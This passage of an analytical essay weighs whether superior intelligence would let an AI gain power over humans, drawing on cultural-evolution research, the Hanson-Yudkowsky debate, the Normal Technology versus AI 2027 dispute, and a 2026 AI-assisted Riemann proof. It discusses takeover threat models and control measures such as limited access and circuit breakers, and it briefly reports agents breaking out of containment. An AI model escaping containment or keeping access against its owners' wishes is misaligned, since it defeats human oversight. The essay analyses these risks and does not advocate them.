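In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker starts from the same evolutionary arms race as Yudkowsky's fable. He argues that humans have an enormous advantage in it because they can reason about cause and effect and invent a new trap or poison within a lifetime, while their prey need many generations to respond.

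Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö of South America. The hunters had smoked a burrow and dug several holes without finding the animal. One then tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow as far as it would go and twirled it while the others listened with their ears to the ground. He broke off the vine at the entrance and laid it along the surface to measure the distance. They dug at that spot and found the armadillo on the first attempt. The hunters used both old know-how and some that was new that day.

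Pinker argues that reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together because each made the others more useful. Knowledge is unusually good to trade because people keep it when they share it. Someone who teaches another person to fish, for example, can still fish. He therefore thinks it unnecessary to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining how the human mind evolved.

Boyd and colleagues reply that the ease of copying can't by itself make a population better adapted. To take a made-up example, suppose a technique gives a benefit of 10, but the effort of discovering it takes away 4, so someone who works it out alone gains 6. The first people to copy it gain the full 10, so copying spreads. But as more people copy other copiers, more of them end up with techniques that no longer suit the conditions. Copying stops spreading when copied techniques work only 60 percent of the time,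 because copiers then gain 6 on average, the same as everyone would gain if nobody copied.

Culture helps only if it also produces better techniques. Boyd and colleagues suggest that it does so when people improve a bow that already works, combine the best features of several bows, or copy others only when they can't judge for themselves. This is a good answer to the claim that culture merely spreads the effort of discovery. But it still requires individual judgment, since somebody has to notice which bow shoots farther.

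Their own example of the kayak shows both intelligence and culture contributing. In 1824 a respected Greenlandic hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to steady his kayak so that he could shoot from it. He tried trailing a line, then fixed a wooden plate to the stern, imitating a European ship's rudder, but neither worked well. Younger hunters copied the plate badly and, out of embarrassment, hid their crude versions below the waterline, where the plate worked better. Over the next 50 years hunters refined it into the modern keel. Reimer had chosen the problem and begun the search, though the solution was an accident.

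A custom can also work for centuries before anyone knows why. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) retells Henrich's example of corn, which ancient Mexicans soaked in a solution of burnt seashells. Europeans and Americans skipped this step, and about three million Americans developed a vitamin deficiency, which killed up to 100,000 of them. Cooks who add wood ash to corn, which has the same benefit, told researchers it was just their custom. But once scientists identified the missing vitamin in 1937, they could protect people who had never learned the custom.

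### Why other apes have no kayaks

Chimpanzees also learn from one another, and some groups have their own traditions. But Boyd and colleagues know of no convincing case in which another species has built up techniques too complex for one animal to learn alone. An appeal to culture doesn't explain what it is about humans that lets culture accumulate.

A 2022 paper, *The origins of human cumulative culture*, suggests that humans differ from other species in degree. Other species have most of the abilities that researchers once thought unique to humans, such as teaching and some understanding of other minds. On this view, humans have them to a greater degree because their ancestors depended more on passing on foraging skills, so natural selection favored good learners more strongly. Henrich similarly thinks a change in environment started the process, with no special mutation beforehand.

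If they are right, culture came first and made the human brain what it is. But a chimpanzee raised among the Netsilik would still lack that brain. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore a good explanation of why humans rule the Earth and chimpanzees don't, but a poor description of what one human brain can do.

### Throwing and running

One reader on LessWrong objected that humans were never merely squishy. They throw far better than gorillas, and they can chase an animal until it collapses from the heat because they sweat, which the reader called humanity's other superpower. Another commenter replied that for every mental strength, someone could name a physical one that also contributed, and vice versa, and that what matters is which comparison is informative. This commenter predicted that engineers would find the AI equivalent of sweating much easier to build than the AI equivalent of a brain.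 The first reader agreed but still liked to correct the picture of big brains in feeble bodies.

The correction is fair, though the human ability to run long distances is not purely physical. Henrich argues that people evolved springy arches and other adaptations for distance running only after they had learned to carry water and follow tracks. Hunters who sweat for hours need water to keep running.

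### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the inventor of the mouse

The economist Robin Hanson raised a modern version of the cultural argument in a 2008 blog debate, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). His example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if a small group with brilliant ideas could ever race ahead of everyone else, this one should have, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. He concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

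Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was using the wrong comparison. He thought an AI would be a change on the scale of the first human brains, and that even farming "sets too low a standard". He attributed the difference mainly to how much each success helps win the next and how quickly a competitor's output feeds its own further progress. Engelbart's tools made his team somewhat more productive but did not give anyone a better brain. Hanson said he did not see why AIs would have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

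Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later used the history of culture to support his own position. People invented farming, science and computers but couldn't use these advances to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its advances to make similar improvements to itself, so he expects it to progress much faster than humanity did. He contrasts this with a view he attributes to Hanson, that any one AI would matter little compared with an economy of more than seven billion people.

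Hanson's argument about Engelbart is stronger than Yudkowsky's, and his point applies to most inventions. Yudkowsky is right that no human team has been able to redesign its own brains, so the record of human teams is weak evidence about a machine that could redesign its own mind. But the precedent he prefers, the rise of humans, doesn't settle the matter either. Humans took over the world using both their brains and their culture, and the dispute is about how much each contributed.

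### What the dispute changes for AI

A sufficiently clever machine might need little from anyone else if human power comes mostly from intelligence. But if that power comes mostly from culture, a clever machine on its own is more like one of Franklin's officers, who were able and well equipped but lacked the knowledge that would have saved them.

An AI trained on human writing would inherit much of what people have learned over thousands of years, but not all of it. The Netsilik passed on their skills without books, and people often can't explain why their own methods work, so the AI might have to learn many practical skills by trying them.

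The owners of such an AI could also run many copies, which could share what they learned and build on it, much as Henrich says large, well-connected populations do. But a human population also improves its tools by combining different people's methods. Copies of one program would begin with the same knowledge and blind spots, so they would have less to teach one another until their experiences diverged.

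## Would a smarter machine gain power?

Unlike early humans, a smarter-than-human AI would appear in a world that people already run. The lions and wolves in Yudkowsky's fable did not build the Squishy Things (early humans), watch them or decide what they could have. The AI would inherit much of human culture from its training data, but the guns and money it might want would already belong to someone. Humans' rise to power therefore supports a forecast about machines only if intelligence also brings power over rivals who can see what is happening and respond.

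### Capability without power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, which is close to Yudkowsky's meaning. But they think humans get it from technology, not intelligence, since people today are biologically similar to ancestors who could do far less. They see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people using it.

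Yudkowsky would answer that technology comes from minds too. The more practical part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds even if he is right. People fear that growing capability will give AI systems power, and that humans will lose control as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability may grow indefinitely, and propose to stop it from giving the systems power. Engineers already have methods for this, such as giving a program access only to what its task requires, keeping its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it passes a set limit.

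They also expect slow adoption to limit what AI does. They once listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk, and found that most relied on statistical techniques several decades old. A newer tool for predicting sepsis, from the medical software company Epic, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on someone having already noticed the problem. Similarly, electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories had to change their layout and retrain their workers before they gained much.

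"Normal" technology can still be very important, as electricity and the internet are. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor add that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable. A larger gap in their case is that they leave out military AI, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs its own analysis. The omission matters because armies have unusually strong reasons to adopt a dangerous technology quickly, and because "Intelligence is no match for a gun" was one of the objections Yudkowsky set out to answer.

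### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The fullest reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The project also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and improves very fast. Its members argue that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that hospitals buying official software are among the most cautious. They cite one study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Much of this use had no institutional approval.

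These surveys are good evidence of fast adoption but weaker evidence about power, since a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still decides on the treatment. The project's better example is the AI companies, which face little regulation, know how to use their own models, and can use each new model to build the next one without waiting for hospitals or factories to change.

The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits both tasks and that humans are already near the limit. The AI Futures Project accepts that limits exist but sees no reason for them to lie at the human level. Its members write that assuming so would be like learning that the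 fastest human runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light.

The AI Futures Project points out that the best performance in forecasting keeps improving. Around 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study forecasting with formal statistics, and identified a small group of "superforecasters" who outdid the previous best. About 30 years later the forecasting site Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Someone looking for the human limit in 1980 would probably have picked professional pundits and been wrong. But these improvements were all made by people, and the project's members concede that forecasting may be closer to its limit than something like energy generation. Persuasion is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in one well-known evaluation the most a person stood to lose was a £20 bonus, which would go to charity.

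The project's members use a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens to explain why they distrust ordinary safeguards. In the joke, a good password will protect you from most criminals, but nothing will protect you if Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, wants your data. They think a hostile superintelligence would be like the Mossad. But a state gives the Mossad its budget, agents and legal authority, and the two sides disagree about whether a clever machine could acquire anything similar.

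*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, not because his brain is the best optimizer on Earth. Yudkowsky makes part of this point when he remarks that money exists because people go on believing in it. An AI could understand money perfectly and still have none. It would have to earn it, steal it or persuade someone to hand it over.

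Members of both camps later found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Their joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), defines "strong AGI" as systems that can do virtually everything people do at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. Everyone who signed agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI would not be one if it were deployed within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it that soon, because they think such a system can't be built in a laboratory and would need long experience of the real world. They therefore dispute both whether Yudkowsky's premise will come true and what would follow if it did.

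### The Riemann hypothesis

Yudkowsky's list of promises that together "just sound wrong" includes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and is 17 million lines long. Williams (2026) thinks that is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

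A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves matches the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that number theorists had already written in Lean's shared library, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

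In the letter that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had combined two ideas in a simpler setting and guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. He writes that "Claude began to leave me in awe" after that. One of Claude's suggestions used theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. To study a sum of length X over the prime numbers, Claude proposed a chain of √X such lifts, so a sum of length one million would need a thousand of them. Alpöge expected fellow mathematicians to fall out of their chairs when they read that line.

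Almost nobody had expected a proof so soon. According to Mowshowitz, forecasters on Metaculus had recently predicted 2035, and as late as July they were predicting the 2040s. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that expert forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous problems with million-dollar prizes, would be solved by the end of the year. These people knew the subject far better than the fable's narrator knew metalworking, but they still didn't foresee a route that took Alpöge and Claude about six weeks. Their forecasts are a good example of the failure of imagination that Yudkowsky described.

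In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium Problems. He wrote this in September, after OpenAI solved another of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Aaronson is impatient with people who now say such results were never the test.

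Yudkowsky compared the Riemann proof to a private company's announcement that it had a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is well short of weapons grade but made by a process that might soon get there. He argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. His inference is reasonable for tasks with a quick and certain test. But Williams considers it possible that the ability hardly extends beyond mathematics and coding, and that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics yet struggle to plan a wedding.

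A proof of the Riemann hypothesis also needed nobody's permission and had no opponent. A machine seeking power could face human rivals, who can change the locks, call the police or cut off its electricity. In his LessWrong post *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (2026), Josh Snider makes the related point that superhuman research arrived before "broad real-world autonomy", an order he calls lucky. One commenter asked how the two differ. The difference is less clear than Snider suggests, since he also says that people can leave Claude working unsupervised on their computers for weeks. Still, leaving an AI to work on a proof does not give it authority over anyone.

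### The other promises

The rest of the list is mostly unfulfilled. Nobody has visited Mars or found a grand unified theory that physicists accept. There is no general cure for cancer, and no cure for aging or stupidity. The most progress has been on obesity, through drugs such as semaglutide, but human researchers developed semaglutide before today's language models existed.

AI has helped with cancer in ways that are valuable but more modest than the cure the essay mentions, such as finding tumors earlier. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it.

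Narayanan and Kapoor offer a good explanation for this unevenness. New medical knowledge usually requires experiments on people, and society limits how fast anyone can run them. A computer can check a proof in a day, while a drug that slows aging might need years of trials to show that it worked. The AI Futures Project replies that future systems may learn much more from each observation. Its example is that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars took two decades. Better use of data would reduce the number of experiments, but a trial of an aging drug would still have to wait for patients to age.

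### Acting and earning online

Yudkowsky asked why an AI would need a robot body to do anything interesting over the Internet. Consumers can now buy an AI that acts online without one. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that OpenAI has opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things on its own initiative, using whatever accounts its user connects.

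The doubt about a body was therefore wrong, but a Dot has only the power its user gives it. It spends the user's money in the user's name, using access the user granted. An AI that kept its access against its user's wishes would be much better evidence for the wider thesis. Aaronson counts agents breaking out of containment among the old prophecies that have come true, so people can't assume that every system will stay within the access they give it. But escaping a test environment falls far short of keeping property after its owners have noticed.

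Researchers have also begun to test whether an AI could earn money. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to do, and counted how often the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent did so on 2.5 percent of the projects, but that was more than a year ago, and models have improved a great deal since.

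The index measures the quality of finished work, not whether an agent can find a client, settle a price or get paid. The fee would normally go to whoever runs the agent. A high score would make it easier to believe that an AI could earn money, but would be little evidence that it could keep any. Freelancing is also a poor test of what happens when people resist, because clients want their projects done.

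### Where the gains shrink

Other evidence suggests that impressive ability often produces modest results. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, and it raised labor productivity by less than one percentage point. Those figures are more than two years old, and the AI Futures Project doubts that hours of use are the right measure. Its members point out that Amazon has changed how people shop even though the average person spends only a few minutes a week on it.

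Gains can also shrink because a job has many parts. Writing code is one step in making a product, and when it gets faster, the other steps still limit the pace. In their joint statement, both camps apply the same reasoning to AI research. They think that until strong AGI arrives, automating one part of the research will make other parts the bottleneck, so progress will speed up but not dramatically. A system that could do every part would remove this limit, which is why the *AI 2027* camp expects such rapid change afterwards.

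Test scores can exaggerate how useful a model is at work. OpenAI's older model GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent on the bar exam for lawyers, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the exam mostly rewards recalling and applying the law, which language models do well. Sorting legal requests by subject has clear right answers, but preparing a court filing takes judgment, and good lawyers may disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that researchers who gave AI systems to working professionals generally found a modest benefit. The two camps agree that test scores can exaggerate usefulness but disagree about how much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI.

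Gaining power over people takes many decisions that are more like the court filing than the exam, so high exam scores are a poor guide to whether a machine could do it. But 50 years is a bold forecast when AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. Williams notes that a language model first resolved a somewhat famous problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, exactly six months before Alpöge released the Riemann proof.

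### AI as a product

Yudkowsky wrote that venture capitalists had asked how a true AI would be commercialized, and he called this "a framing problem". He seems to have meant that a mind able to cure aging would change the world too much for anyone to think of it as a product. Yet companies that sell AI built the systems that have come closest to a true AI. The Riemann proof came from Alpöge, an employee of one of these companies. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), he released it the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and he admitted that the timing was terrible but denied a commercial motive.

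The investors asked a sensible question about how AI would get built, since training large models costs a great deal and sales help pay for it. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so Yudkowsky may still be right about what would happen after someone did.

The Squishy Things in the fable have to make everything themselves, but customers give a commercial AI email accounts, payment details and computers because they find it useful. It could therefore acquire a lot of access without outwitting anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor think the market will help to keep such systems under control, because a badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. This is plausible for errors that customers notice, but the market gives less protection against a system that works well for years and that a business depends on too much to switch off.

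### Building without understanding

Yudkowsky writes that someone who understood intelligence deeply enough "could create and shape that power". Developers have since created very capable systems without that understanding, as he had thought possible in 2006, but they have had less success shaping them. In their joint statement in Asterisk, both camps agree that alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, is unsolved. They expect AI systems to keep having alignment flaws that evaluations often fail to detect, and they advise against giving any system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned.

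The Riemann proof raises the same difficulty about an AI's output. Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own checks accepted all 175,187 files. He has also been writing a human-readable version with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November the draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright, although the Lean code proves everything it needs.

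Mathematicians can rely on a proof they do not yet understand because the theorem is stated exactly and a computer can check each step. No comparable check exists for an email, a business plan or political advice. The auditing and monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would therefore be hardest when an AI deals with people, which is also when the AI would have the most opportunity to gain power.
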